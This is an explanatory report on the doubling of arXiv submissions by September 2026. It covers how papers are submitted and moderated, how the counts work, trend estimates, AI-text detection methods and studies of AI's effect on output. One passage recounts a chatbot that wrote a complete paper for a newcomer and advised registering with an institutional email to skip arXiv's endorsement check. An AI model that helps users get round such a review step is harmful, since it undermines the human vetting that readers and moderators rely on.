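# The surge in arXiv submissions in autumn 2026 and the part AI played in it

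## What arXiv is and how a paper gets onto it

arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, received 40,363 submissions, or newly arrived papers, in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited everyone who sends in papers to two new ones a month, a step that Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced on arXiv's behalf as a stopgap. News reports treated the limit as a sign that the service was breaking down: Gault (2026) wrote that arXiv could not keep up with "AI slop", a critics' term for low-effort material produced with AI, and the Spanish-language site RedUSERS (2026) that slop had overwhelmed it.

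### Why researchers post preprints

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to people in the same field, who check it, ask for changes and advise for or against publication. This takes months, and heise online, a German technology news site, attributes much of arXiv's popularity to the chance to bypass the process, at least temporarily. Several sites host preprints, and Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, calls arXiv the largest.

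Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists value arXiv first for its speed. A result that would otherwise spend months in peer review can reach the whole field by the next evening. Physics Today (2007) described arXiv as the place where many physicists looked every day for new work, and nearly twenty years later CERN Courier (2026) still called it the main channel for papers in physics, mathematics and computer science before peer review. Speed also helps to settle priority, the credit for reaching a result first. arXiv records when an author completes a submission, so a group delayed six months by a slow referee keeps its claim. arXiv is also free. In *Research paper overload*, Lemire (2026), a computer scientist who began posting early, values it as a convenient way to find research without a paywall.

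By 2006, arXiv already held nearly every paper in some research areas. In such areas, much of the field may not see a paper for months if it isn't on arXiv, so a rule about who may post there, or how often, can affect careers.

### One paper, step by step

Suppose a doctoral student in mathematics finishes a first paper at the end of October 2026. The student registers an account, because arXiv accepts papers only from registered authors and, under its *Submission Guidelines*, expects them to submit their own work rather than leave it to a third party. However many authors a paper has, one person submits it from their account. The October limit applies to that person, not to every author, as the astrophysicist and blogger telescoper (2026) noted the day after the announcement.

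A newcomer also needs an endorsement: an established arXiv author has to confirm that this person may submit in the field. Until January 2026 an email address at a university or research institute was enough to get past this step, and Library Learning Space (2026) reported that it no longer is. Under the procedure that arXiv describes in *Math Endorsement*, the student starts a submission, picks a category and receives an email with a link to pass on to a possible endorser. A thesis adviser who posts on arXiv is the obvious person to ask. Failing that, the page of any related paper on the site shows which of its authors can endorse. One yes is enough, and the student will not need another for later papers in the same category. (A student with a university address who had already co-authored a paper on arXiv, and had claimed it in the system, could skip the request.)

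arXiv asks little of the endorser, who should either know the student or look at the paper but need not read it closely or check that it is right. The endorser should refuse if the author does not know the basic facts of the field, or if the work has no connection with current research in it.

The student then uploads the files. Most mathematicians write in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which the author types commands for the formulas and the computer lays out the page. arXiv asks for this source text rather than a PDF made from it, because it aims to store articles in formats that will last. The site identifies the main file, suggests files to delete and builds a PDF for the student to inspect. If a figure is missing, or a file name has a capital letter where the source text has a small one, the build can fail and the student has to try again. The student also enters a title and abstract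 and grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the paper. The whole process takes an experienced author perhaps a quarter of an hour. Once the student presses the final button, the paper counts as a submission, even if it never becomes public.

Software checks each paper first, and one of the automated checks had been running for about 15 years when the October limit came in. In 2007 Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, told Physics Today of a plan to compare new papers with the 400,000 already on the server and to warn authors whose text overlapped suspiciously with someone else's. He wondered whether this would change people's habits or only teach them to alter more words. Since June 2011, according to *Text overlap clutters scientific papers* (2014), arXiv has compared every new article with its entire database, which takes less than a second per paper. If the overlap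 is large, arXiv displays a note saying so beside the paper. The note is not an accusation of plagiarism, since authors often reuse their own earlier text, and it does not by itself keep a paper off the site. Because the check looks for copied text, it finds little in new text written by a language model.

A moderator then checks the paper's content and the category its author chose. Moderators are volunteers who hold the highest degree in their field. The moderator may move the student's paper from number theory to combinatorics, or may add a cross-listing, which puts it into the daily mailing of a second category. Many readers follow only the mailings for their own categories, so these decisions partly determine who sees the paper.

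arXiv puts a paper on hold if something needs a closer look. The cause may be technical, such as broken references, stray line numbers or a PDF whose text a computer cannot read, or the moderator may want more time. In *Why is my submission on Hold?* arXiv gave 48 hours as the usual wait, while in *Submission Status* it warns of several days. Deleting the paper and submitting it again makes the wait longer.

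If nothing stops the paper, arXiv makes it public at a fixed hour, in what is called the announcement. According to *Availability of submissions*, papers that arrive by 14:00 US Eastern time generally appear at 20:00 the same day, but arXiv announces nothing on Fridays or Saturdays. If the student submits at 13:00 on Thursday 29 October, the paper can appear that evening, but if the student submits at 15:00, it waits until Sunday 1 November. It then has an October time stamp but a November identifier, the permanent number other researchers use to cite it, because arXiv assigns the number only at announcement and never backdates it.

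Until then, the student can take the paper back and correct it, without delay if the corrected files are in before the 14:00 deadline. Afterwards the paper is part of the permanent record. arXiv will consider an author's request to remove it only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work, though arXiv may itself withdraw a paper that breaks its rules. An author who finds a mistake replaces the paper with a new version, so a paper revised four times still counts as one submission.

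### What moderators judge

Moderation is separate from peer review, though in both an expert reads the manuscript and can reject it. A moderator first checks whether the paper meets the ordinary standards of scholarly writing, including proper sections, figures and references, professional language, a reasonably neutral tone and general signs of care. The paper must also fall within a subject that arXiv covers and be of lasting interest to researchers in that subject. Course projects, research proposals, news items and papers that still need heavy revision may not meet this last requirement. arXiv also requires an English version of every paper. When it introduced this rule, Ralph Wijers, the astrophysicist who chairs its Editorial Advisory Council, told Physics Today that moderators cannot judge work in languages they do not know.

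Moderators also consider originality and significance, which overlaps with peer review. arXiv may decline a paper that they find lacking in either, even if a journal has already accepted it. But moderators don't work through the proof or rerun the analysis, so a paper can pass moderation and still be wrong. The author gets no referee's report, and arXiv says explicitly that hosting a paper does not mean approving its methods or conclusions. Next-day announcement would probably be impossible if volunteers had to verify every theorem.

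An author can appeal if arXiv declines a paper. According to arXiv's *Appealing a moderation decision*, staff put the paper back on hold where they can, and an appellate moderator considers both the paper and the original decision, on top of the usual daily work. The outcome is final, and the author gets no feedback. In some cases arXiv will not consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper.

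### AI tools and the author's responsibility

Much of what a moderator can see without checking the research itself is how the paper is written and presented, and any author can now use a language model to do that well. arXiv does not forbid this, and Boboris repeated in the October announcement that authors may use AI as a tool to support their research. The policy behind that statement has three parts.

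Authors must report any significant use of sophisticated tools, which expressly include text-to-text generative AI, following their field's usual practice for reporting methods. Everyone who signs a paper takes full individual responsibility for all of its contents, however they were produced. If a model produces a false reference, a plagiarised passage or a misleading claim that ends up in the paper, the authors are at fault. They also may not list an AI tool as an author, which is consistent with the rule on responsibility because a language model cannot take responsibility for a paper.

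arXiv's policy does not limit how much of a paper a model may write. It allows AI-assisted papers, whose authors used a model for part of the research or writing and stand behind the result. As worded, it also allows AI-generated papers, in which a model produced most of the text and perhaps the research too, provided that the authors report this and take responsibility for every line. The problem is unchecked AI output, because the authors have put their names to material that none of them properly read or verified before submitting it.

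The duty to report is the weaker part. arXiv does not define "significant". Correcting spelling presumably doesn't count and using a model to find a proof presumably does, but much everyday drafting and editing lies in between. A moderator who has only the manuscript and its source files also cannot be sure whether an author who reports no AI use is telling the truth.

### Who runs arXiv and who pays for it

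Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It ran on a computer under a desk with little human attention and received about ten papers a month. Physicists used it first, and Lemire recalls that mathematicians and computer scientists gradually followed. It now also covers statistics, economics, quantitative biology, quantitative finance, and electrical engineering and systems science. Cornell University hosted it for 25 years. In 2022 Ginsparg predicted that the collection would take about four and a half years to pass 3 million articles; it took four, according to an arXiv post excerpted by the Open Access Tracking Project (2026).

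On 1 July 2026 arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit corporation. It gave its growth as a main reason. It also hoped to change its technology faster and to raise money more easily, since some funders abroad prefer to give to a separate organisation rather than an American university. On 30 July it named Penelope Lewis as its first chief executive (announcement reproduced in Price, 2026). Her starting date was 17 August, about six weeks before the limit on submissions.

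Lewis reports to a board of eight. Under *Board of Directors*, arXiv says that Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds research in mathematics and science, each appoint four directors until the end of July 2031, and that the board may add up to four more. Its chair is Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, which reports on papers that journals have withdrawn. Researchers and librarians advise arXiv through three councils. When arXiv created them, UKSG reported that the Science Advisory Council would deal with long-term policy and strategy, and the Editorial Advisory Council with more specific questions of policy and process.

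arXiv is funded by Simons Foundation International, membership fees from universities, libraries and research laboratories, and donations. Shortly before the separation, it had a budget of about $6 million a year and a staff of about 27. Physics Today put average submissions at roughly 24,000 a month in January 2026, so the budget works out to about $20 per new paper. That figure doesn't include the moderators' time, because they are unpaid. Authors don't pay to submit, so a doubling of submissions brings in no extra fees.

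## What the figure of 40,000 counts

The figure of 40,363 for September 2026 counts only new papers. It excludes revised versions of old papers and papers added to a second category, which arXiv also handles on a working day. Including them could have made the figure much larger, and would have made earlier years look much busier too.

### New papers, revisions and cross-listings

The figure is part of *Monthly Submissions*, arXiv's chart of the new submissions it has received each month since August 1991. Boboris showed September 2026 as the latest bar and called it a record. arXiv counts each paper once in the chart, even if the paper appears in several categories.

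The figure leaves out many items. According to arXiv's *Annual Report 2022*, each day's announcement that year contained between 650 and 1,300 new papers, and staff handled another 450 to 1,000 items such as replacements and cross-listings. With 21 or 22 announcement days in a month, these would have added roughly 10,000 to 22,000 items to a monthly average of about 15,500 new papers. A count of everything in 2022 could therefore have been between 25,000 and 37,000 a month, and 40,363 would hardly look like a surge by comparison.

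Cross-listings also make it risky to add up the numbers on arXiv's subject pages. For January 2025, *Article statistics for 2025* gives 1,362 articles in the physics section and, separately, 736 cross-listings to it. A paper on the physics of traffic might be listed primarily in one section and cross-listed in another. A reader who adds both numbers for every section would count that paper twice.

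Revisions can make a steady rate of submissions look like a surge. Fowlie simulated this after someone attributed an apparent jump in the latest month to AI revisions. The simulation assumes 250 new papers a month for five years, each replaced by a revised version when it is published about six months later. If a database keeps only the newest version of each paper and files it under that version's date, a month from three years ago holds only about 250 revisions, because the papers that first appeared in it have moved to later dates. The current month holds 250 revisions plus 250 new papers that have not yet been revised, so it looks twice as busy even though the rate of new papers has not changed. arXiv's monthly series avoids this error because it does not count revisions.

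The number of papers arXiv receives in a month can differ from the number it announces, because moderators refuse some papers, authors withdraw others before the announcement, and some are still on hold when the month ends. Papers that arrive in the last days of a month may also not become public until the next, but this has a smaller effect than refusals, which have become more common. Data & Society, a US research institute, reported that arXiv's rejection rate had long been low and stable but has climbed sharply since 2023.

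arXiv's word for the 40,363 is "received", which suggests that refused papers are included. The totals on its own statistics page point the other way. On 12 March 2026 arXiv gave the total number of submissions as 2,980,812 and the number of articles available on the site as 2,983,243. The difference is 2,431, which is exactly the number of articles that arXiv had taken over from elsewhere instead of receiving them directly. That leaves no room for refused papers, and in almost 35 years there must have been many. So the running total seems to cover only papers that got through moderation. If arXiv compiles its monthly figures in the same way, more than 40,363 new papers arrived in September 2026, and moderators had more to deal with than the headline number suggests.

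This uncertainty matters less for comparisons over time, provided that arXiv has used one method throughout. It presents the figures for 2016, 2024 and 2026 as a single series, so the doubling is probably real whether they count papers received or papers announced. If the refusal rate has risen, the number received has grown faster than the number announced.

### The series from 2016 to 2026

The table contains both yearly averages and figures for single months. Most of the averages are a year's total divided by twelve. The totals for 2021 to 2023 are in arXiv's *Annual Report* for each year. The figure for 2020 is an estimate based on arXiv's statement that submissions grew by about 2% in 2021.

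| Year | Average new submissions a month | Single months |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 9,869 (September) |
| 2017 | 10,293 | – |
| 2019 | 12,989 | – |
| 2020 | about 14,800 | – |
| 2021 | 15,136 | 17,273 (March, then a record) |
| 2022 | 15,474 | 17,551 (October, then a record) |
| 2023 | 17,374 | 20,710 (October, then a record) |
| 2024 | – | 20,569 (September) |
| 2025 | – | about 26,000 (September, then a record) |
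| 2026 | – | 40,363 (September, then a record) |

(The 2021 report itself gives an average of 15,500 a month, which does not fit its own total of 181,630 for the year.)

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, breaking the record set in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

A single month should be compared with the same month in another year, not with a monthly average or a different month. October was the busiest month of both 2022 and 2023, and October 2023 was slightly busier than September 2024, so comparing those two months could wrongly suggest that arXiv had stopped growing. The number of weekdays also matters, since September 2024 had 21 and September 2026 had 22. Between those two Septembers, new submissions per weekday rose 87%, from about 980 to about 1,835, while the monthly total rose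 96%. Either rise can fairly be called a doubling, though the word slightly overstates the weekday figure.

The growth was also uneven within those two years. Submissions rose by about 26% between September 2024 and September 2025, and by about 55% in the following twelve months. arXiv's running totals imply about 587,000 new submissions between the start of 2024 and 12 March 2026, or some 22,000 a month, which is close to the average of 24,000 a month that Physics Today gave in January 2026. Much of the climb to 40,000 therefore probably happened in the spring and summer of 2026.

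### The baseline of 15,000

People who cite the September figure often add that arXiv received no more than 15,000 papers a month "before AI". Whether that is true depends on what "before AI" means and whether 15,000 is meant as a typical monthly total or a maximum.

The most natural dividing line is the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which gave anyone with a web browser a tool that could write fluent academic prose. As an average for the period before that, 15,000 papers a month is only slightly too low, since arXiv received 15,136 new papers in a typical month of 2021 and 15,474 in a typical month of 2022. It was not a ceiling, however, because arXiv received 17,273 papers in March 2021 and 17,551 in October 2022, the last full month before the release.

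A ceiling of 15,000 submissions a month might fit 2019. The average that year was about 13,000, and if the busiest month was 13% or 14% above average, as in 2021 and 2022, the peak would have been just under 15,000. In 2020 the average was about 14,800, so some months almost certainly exceeded 15,000. Someone who thinks that AI began to matter for research papers only when models could carry out long tasks by themselves might date the change to 2024 or 2025, and by then 20,000 submissions a month was ordinary.

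Comparing September 2026 with 15,000 or with 15,474 makes little difference, since its total was about 2.7 times the first figure and 2.6 times the second. It was 2.3 times the previous monthly record, set in October 2022.

A worse problem with any fixed baseline is that arXiv was already growing. Submissions had risen in almost every period since 1991, as more researchers began posting their work, and they would have kept rising over the four years to 2026 even without language models. Subtracting 15,000 from 40,363 leaves about 25,400 papers, but AI does not account for all of them. Identifying what is unusual about 2026 requires an estimate of how many papers the earlier growth would have brought.

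### How far 2026 lies above the old trend

Take the three September figures in Boboris's announcement. Between 2016 and 2024 submissions went from 9,869 to 20,569, a factor of 2.08 over eight years. The yearly growth rate is the eighth root of that factor minus one:

(20,569 / 9,869)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 0.096, or 9.6% a year.

Between 2024 and 2026 they went from 20,569 to 40,363, a factor of 1.96 over two years:

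(40,363 / 20,569)^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 0.40, or 40% a year.

At the first rate submissions double in about seven and a half years. At the second they double in about two.

If submissions had kept growing at 9.6% a year after September 2024, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 (20,569 × 1.096²) in September 2026. It received about 15,700 more than that. The same calculation gives about 22,500 for September 2025, when arXiv received 26,000, about 3,500 more. More than three quarters of the gap therefore opened between September 2025 and September 2026.

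The 9.6% is an average over a period of uneven growth. New submissions grew by 11% in 2019 and about 14% in 2020, then by only 2% in each of the next two years, and by 12% in 2023. The pandemic probably explains part of this, since researchers stuck at home may have finished papers early in 2020 and then had less new data to write about in 2021. Other trend lines would therefore have been reasonable too. The period also extends nearly two years past the release of ChatGPT, so what counts here as normal growth may already include some effect of AI.

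How much do these choices matter? The next table repeats the calculation under four assumptions.

| How the old growth continues | Expected in September 2026 | Actual figure minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% a year, from the Septembers of 2016 and 2024 | about 24,700 | about 15,700 |
| The same, corrected for the number of weekdays | about 26,200 | about 14,200 |
| A constant number of extra papers each year, about 1,340 | about 23,200 | about 17,100 |
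| 8.5% a year, from the yearly averages of 2017 to 2022 only | about 21,800 | about 18,600 |

The last row uses only years that ended before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and it gives the largest excess. Depending on the assumption, September had between 14,000 and 19,000 more papers than expected from past growth. No yearly growth rate between 2019 and 2023 came close to 40%, so the gap is hard to explain as ordinary variation.

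This excess measures how far 2026 departed from the past, and AI may be only one of several causes. Submission counts have always depended partly on which communities use arXiv. In high-energy physics, where nearly everyone was already posting by the late 1990s, submissions stayed around 8,800 a year throughout the following decade. Submissions in mathematics began to grow quickly in 2002 because more mathematicians adopted the site, and computer science followed from 2007. If another field had moved to arXiv in 2026, the excess would include its papers as well as those that AI helped to produce.

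The excess can also understate AI's part. Some researchers surely used a language model to write papers they would have written anyway, and those papers add nothing to the excess. The 15,700 is therefore not a count of AI-assisted papers. It is also not a count of bad papers, since some of the extra ones may be excellent.

### Which category grew sixfold

Growth was much faster in one part of arXiv than in the rest, but accounts of the October announcement disagree about which part. Gault wrote that submissions had sextupled in computer science as a whole. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and Avasthi (2026), a critic of the new limit, both attributed that growth to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, which is one of many within computer science. According to 闻乐, arXiv announced that submissions to cs.AI had grown more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026,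 while those to its other categories had roughly doubled.

The broader version cannot be right. Computer science made up 33.6% of all new submissions in 2021, and its share had been rising for a decade. Even with no further rise, it would have accounted for about 6,900 of the 20,569 papers in September 2024. Six times that is more than 41,000, which exceeds the number of papers arXiv received in all subjects in September 2026.

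The statement that other categories roughly doubled also needs a small correction. arXiv as a whole grew by a factor of 1.96, so if one category grew sixfold, the others must on average have grown by somewhat less than 1.96. If, for illustration, cs.AI received 1,000 papers in September 2024 and 6,000 two years later, the rest of arXiv would have gone from about 19,600 to about 34,400, a rise of 76%.

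In this example, cs.AI supplies about 5,000 of the 19,800 papers that separate the two Septembers, and the other categories supply nearly 15,000. To account for half of the increase, cs.AI would have needed about 2,000 papers in the first September, nearly a tenth of everything arXiv received. Even then, the other categories would have grown by more than 50% in two years, well over twice their former pace. A category can also gain papers without anyone writing more of them, because authors choose where to file their work and moderators sometimes move it. A paper on language models might be filed under cs.AI, machine learning or computational linguistics. If authors changed which one they chose, one count would rise and another would fall, but the total would still be 40,363.

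## How much of the growth is due to AI

The day after arXiv announced its October limit, telescoper wrote that AI was driving most of the growth in submissions. Boboris, writing for arXiv, made the weaker claim that advanced AI tools were "helping drive" the increases by making parts of research faster and easier. Both claims are hard to test because AI can contribute to a paper in at least four ways, some of which don't change the monthly total.

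### Four parts AI can play

Suppose an astronomer finishes a paper about a new planet and asks a language model to correct the English. AI helped to write the paper, but arXiv would have received it anyway.

AI may also do much of the research. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, used a model this way for a paper on arXiv's submission counts (Contaldi 2026). Under Contaldi's direction, the model fetched the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in about three and three-quarter hours. Contaldi sent it some 60 messages and estimated that the same analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week. A paper produced this way adds to arXiv's total only if its author would not have found the time to write it without AI.

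A third possibility is that established authors submit more. A number theorist who used to finish two papers a year might finish five with a model's help, adding three papers a year.

Finally, AI may bring in people who would never have submitted. Ginsparg told Singh (2025), a researcher at Data & Society, that his son had tried this on a hike by asking a chatbot how to publicise "my new theory of the universe". In under five minutes, the chatbot produced an abstract, a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv. It also advised registering with an institutional email address, which then still let newcomers skip the endorsement requirement.

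These cases overlap, since the newcomer's paper is also AI-written. But most attempts to measure AI use are based only on the writing, so they count the astronomer's corrected English as AI use and provide little evidence about extra papers.

### Estimating AI use from words

The simplest estimates are based on vocabulary. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, words such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal" became much more common in scientific prose. Researchers extend each word's earlier trend and compare it with how often the word appears now. If 1% of abstracts would normally contain "delve" and 6% do, then a model probably put the word into about 5% of them. That 5% is a minimum for the share of AI-assisted abstracts, because many of them do not contain the word.

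Kobak and colleagues used this approach in *Science Advances* in 2025. They searched 14 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had risen abnormally and concluded that at least 10% of the abstracts from 2024 had passed through a language model. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) describe that work and test the method on full papers. They applied a later version of it to ten ordinary astronomical words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect language models to overuse. The result should have been close to zero but was 51%, because papers had grown longer and any word was therefore more likely to appear at least once.

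Another approach treats a body of text as a mixture. Liang and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, fitted a model of this type to abstracts. The researcher first collects abstracts from before ChatGPT, has a language model rewrite them, and measures word frequencies in both sets. The next step is to find the blend of the two that best matches new abstracts. For a single word, the calculation is

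observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × model frequency,

where α is the share of model text. If people use a word once in 1,000 sentences, the model uses it ten times, and new abstracts contain it 2.8 times, α is 0.2, or 20%. Real estimates combine many words. Liang and colleagues found that the share rose fastest in computer science, and Contaldi, who cites their study, adds that it rose most slowly in mathematics.

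Saad and Ting built a mixture model from the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers. They measured how often 38 words typical of AI writing appeared, relative to each paper's length. They took the normal rate from papers written before 2020 and the rate for AI-assisted writing from 392 papers whose authors had declared AI use. They estimate that 20% of papers had traces of a language model in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

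The 54% estimate has a statistical margin of error of plus or minus eight percentage points, but the larger uncertainty is how often people would use these words today if language models did not exist. Other assumptions about this raise the estimate to as much as 80%, and the lowest estimate from any variant of the analysis was 36%.

It is also easy to misread the percentage. Nearly all the declarations mention grammar, clarity or language editing, so Saad and Ting measured the share of papers in which a model had some part in the writing. An author who ran one section through a model to correct the grammar counts. (Only 0.81% of papers in 2025 contained a declaration, about one for every 66 with a trace.)

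Word counts are becoming less reliable too. Authors began to avoid "delve" once it was notorious, and different models favour different words, as *Beyond Via* (2026) notes after comparing real arXiv abstracts with rewritten ones. In Saad and Ting's data, assisted papers used the telltale words 3.5 times as often as normal in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often in 2026. The smaller that factor is, the more a mistake about the normal rate distorts the estimate. For example, if the estimated share of assisted papers is 80%, but ordinary use of the words has risen by 10% without anyone noticing, the correct share is about 69% with the 2023 factor and 55% with the 2026 factor.

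Commercial detectors are programs trained on text known to be written by humans or by machines. They score each document, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as AI-written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) compares one of these detectors, Pangram, with a second method, labelled Alpha, on physics papers from arXiv.

| Year | Physics papers examined | Flagged by Alpha | Flagged by Pangram |
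|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19,492 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 2024 | 20,470 | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 26,904 | 11.6% | 10.2% |

The flagged share for 2025 is nearly the same with both methods, though they may not have flagged the same papers. Since 2023, however, that share has risen more than elevenfold with Pangram and less than fourfold with Alpha. Both figures for 2025 are far below Saad and Ting's 54% for astronomy, probably in large part because theirs includes light editing, which rarely triggers a detector.

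Detectors also make mistakes about individual writers. Contaldi cites research showing that they are biased against people who write English as a second language. These writers also have more reason than most to have a model polish or translate their work. If a physicist does all the research, drafts the paper in Chinese and has a model translate it, every sentence in the English version comes from a machine. A detector that flags the paper is right about the prose, but the flag doesn't show who did the physics. Equally, if a model finds a proof and a mathematician writes it up by hand, no method based on wording will detect the model's contribution.

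### Do authors submit more after they adopt AI?

To find out whether AI increases output, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Kusumegi, Yang, Ginsparg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, and SSRN, which covers social science and law. They left out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result, and ran a mixture-type detector on every abstract. They treated the month of an author's first flagged abstract as the month that author started using AI. They then compared each author's output before and after that month with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

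Relative to the comparison group, adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia gained more (43.0% on arXiv) than researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (23.7%), as one would expect if the main benefit was easier writing in English.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the study dates adoption. Suppose a detector flags one paper in five at random. An author with one paper in a month then has a 20% chance of a flag, but an author with three has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). First flags therefore tend to fall in busy months. The month just before the first flag contains no flagged paper by definition, so it tends to be a slow one. In their mathematical example, output that month is 20% below the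 author's normal level. When later months return to normal, output appears to rise by 25%, even though the author has not changed.

They then repeated the study with meaningless flags. With an AI detector, output appeared to rise by about 43% after adoption. When they instead flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", the apparent rise was about 45%, and with random flags it was about 35%. When they moved the analysis to a period before ChatGPT existed, output still appeared to rise by about 12%.

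Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) that the distortion is real but too small to explain everything. One of their new tests identified adopters by their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, so that the slow month could not affect the result. Output rose by 17.3%, compared with a fall of 0.9% when the same test was run on data from before ChatGPT. This test has no comparison group, so the 17.3% includes any general rise in submissions over those two years. Another test, with a comparison group, found an increase of about 7%, which Kusumegi and colleagues regard as a minimum because some of the comparison group later adopted AI too.

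They do not claim that AI caused even this smaller rise. People who were about to publish more anyway may also have been quicker to try AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which reviews this literature, also finds that AI use is correlated with higher output and that the size of any causal effect is still unknown.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines the output of authors whose papers contained hallucinated references, which are citations to works that do not exist. These authors had published less than comparable colleagues but had caught up by 2025. This is consistent with AI increasing their output, though authors with more papers also have more chances to include a false reference.

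Effects of this size could explain only part of the surge. On the old trend, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, and it received about 15,700 more than that. If every author had adopted AI and raised output by 17.3%, that would have added about 4,300 papers. Even the disputed 36.2% would have added only about 8,900. So either AI's effect on each author has grown a great deal since June 2024, when the data of Kusumegi and colleagues end, or something else contributed. Their data don't cover the models that can carry out a long research task by themselves.

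### What changed at the end of 2025

Contaldi avoided the problems of AI detection by looking instead for dates at which the growth rate of arXiv's monthly submissions changed, after allowing for the usual differences between calendar months and for the number of weekdays. Apart from the pandemic, the growth rate changed twice. It rose in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, and again between December 2025 and February 2026. The second rise came shortly after several companies released agentic models, which can write code, run an analysis and draft a paper with little supervision.

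From January 2022 to November 2025, papers with a computer science listing grew by 24% a year and all others by 8.1%, about arXiv's historical rate. So for three years, anyone could use a chatbot to write papers, but this had not visibly affected the number of papers outside computer science. Then growth in the other fields accelerated. Contaldi compared each field with its own earlier trend. The figures below exclude papers also listed under computer science, except in the last row.

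| Field | Growth, Jan–Sept 2025 | Growth, Jan–Sept 2026 | Above or below own trend, Dec 2025–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% | +26.5% |
| Statistics | 15.1% | 38.3% | +26.1% |
| Quantum physics | 13.3% | 33.6% | +17.7% |
| Economics and finance | 22.5% | 33.9% | +17.2% |
| Condensed matter | 9.2% | 17.1% | +12.3% |
| Astrophysics | 12.1% | 14.3% | +8.8% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% | −12.0% |
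| Computer science | 23.9% | 33.0% | +5.5% |

Astrophysics is evidence that nearly a whole field can use AI for its prose without producing vastly more papers. In *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025*, quoted in telescoper's 2026 blog post of the same name, Lewis, Shah and Alfred counted 16,333 papers in 2024 and 18,660 in 2025. The number of papers thus rose 14%, while the share of astronomy papers with AI traces rose from 20% to 54%. By early 2026 that share had reached 87%, but the number of astrophysics papers was only about 9% above its trend.

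Monthly submissions in mathematics more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, although AI-modified text had spread most slowly in that field. In one survey from early 2026, mathematicians were also the least likely to use a popular agentic coding tool.

The most likely explanation is that AI now speeds up different work in different fields. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the earlier gains in output came largely from faster writing, because project design and data collection still took as long as before. Astronomers, for example, still have to wait for telescope time, but mathematicians can do all their work at a desk, so a model that helps find a proof removes their slowest step.

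Differences within fields mostly support this. From September 2025 to September 2026, submissions in differential geometry grew by a factor of 2.9, while those in numerical analysis and in optimisation, which rely more on computation, grew by a factor of 1.6. In high-energy physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in the first nine months of 2025 to 21.6% in the same months of 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. However, both groups were about 15% above their own earlier trends, although the trend for experimental papers is noisy.

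### New submitters or busier ones

In October 2025, Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came mostly from new submitters, and that long-time contributors had not gone over "to the dark side". A year later, Boboris wrote that monthly submissions per author were rising sharply across repositories. Thomas Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers.

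Both accounts can be true. Contaldi's figures for mathematics show that the number of authors and the number of papers per author both rose. In September 2026, 13,536 different people appeared as authors, compared with 8,267 a year earlier, and the average author appeared on 1.27 papers instead of 1.11. The average paper also had fewer authors, 2.09 instead of 2.33. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to the larger number of authors, 18% to higher output per author and 15% to smaller teams.

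Established authors can raise the number of authors who appear each month by posting more often, so the calculation does not show that two-thirds of the growth came from newcomers. If 1,200 mathematicians each post one paper a year, spread evenly over the months, about 100 of them appear in any given month. If each begins to post two papers a year, about 200 appear each month, nearly all with a single paper. The monthly number of authors doubles and the number of papers per author stays almost the same, although nobody new has arrived. To separate newcomers from established authors, someone would have to look up each person's earlier submissions.

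ArXiv tightened its endorsement rules in January 2026, so a newcomer following the chatbot's advice to Ginsparg's son would still need to find an endorser. Mathematics submissions began to rise steeply in March, after this change. Many of the additional authors were therefore probably people who had posted before or who knew someone who had.

Ginsparg's observation may also concern papers that Contaldi could not see. Part of Ginsparg's evidence was a rising rejection rate, but Contaldi's breakdown by field comes from arXiv's public database, which excludes rejected submissions. Outsiders could have submitted many more papers from 2023 onwards without changing Contaldi's counts if moderators rejected most of them.

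Very active authors became more common. The number of people on more than five mathematics papers in one month rose from 3 to 53, and the highest individual total rose from 6 to 12. Some of this increase happened because there were twice as many papers. When Contaldi drew random samples the size of the earlier set from the later papers, about 8 authors had more than five papers. The small group Dietterich described may well take up much of the moderators' time, but in mathematics it accounts for only a minority of the extra papers.

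Single-author papers also increased, by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. In quantitative biology they rose by 44% even though the field's total fell. This pattern could come from established researchers using models for work that a student or colleague would once have done, or from outsiders working alone.

### Other possible causes

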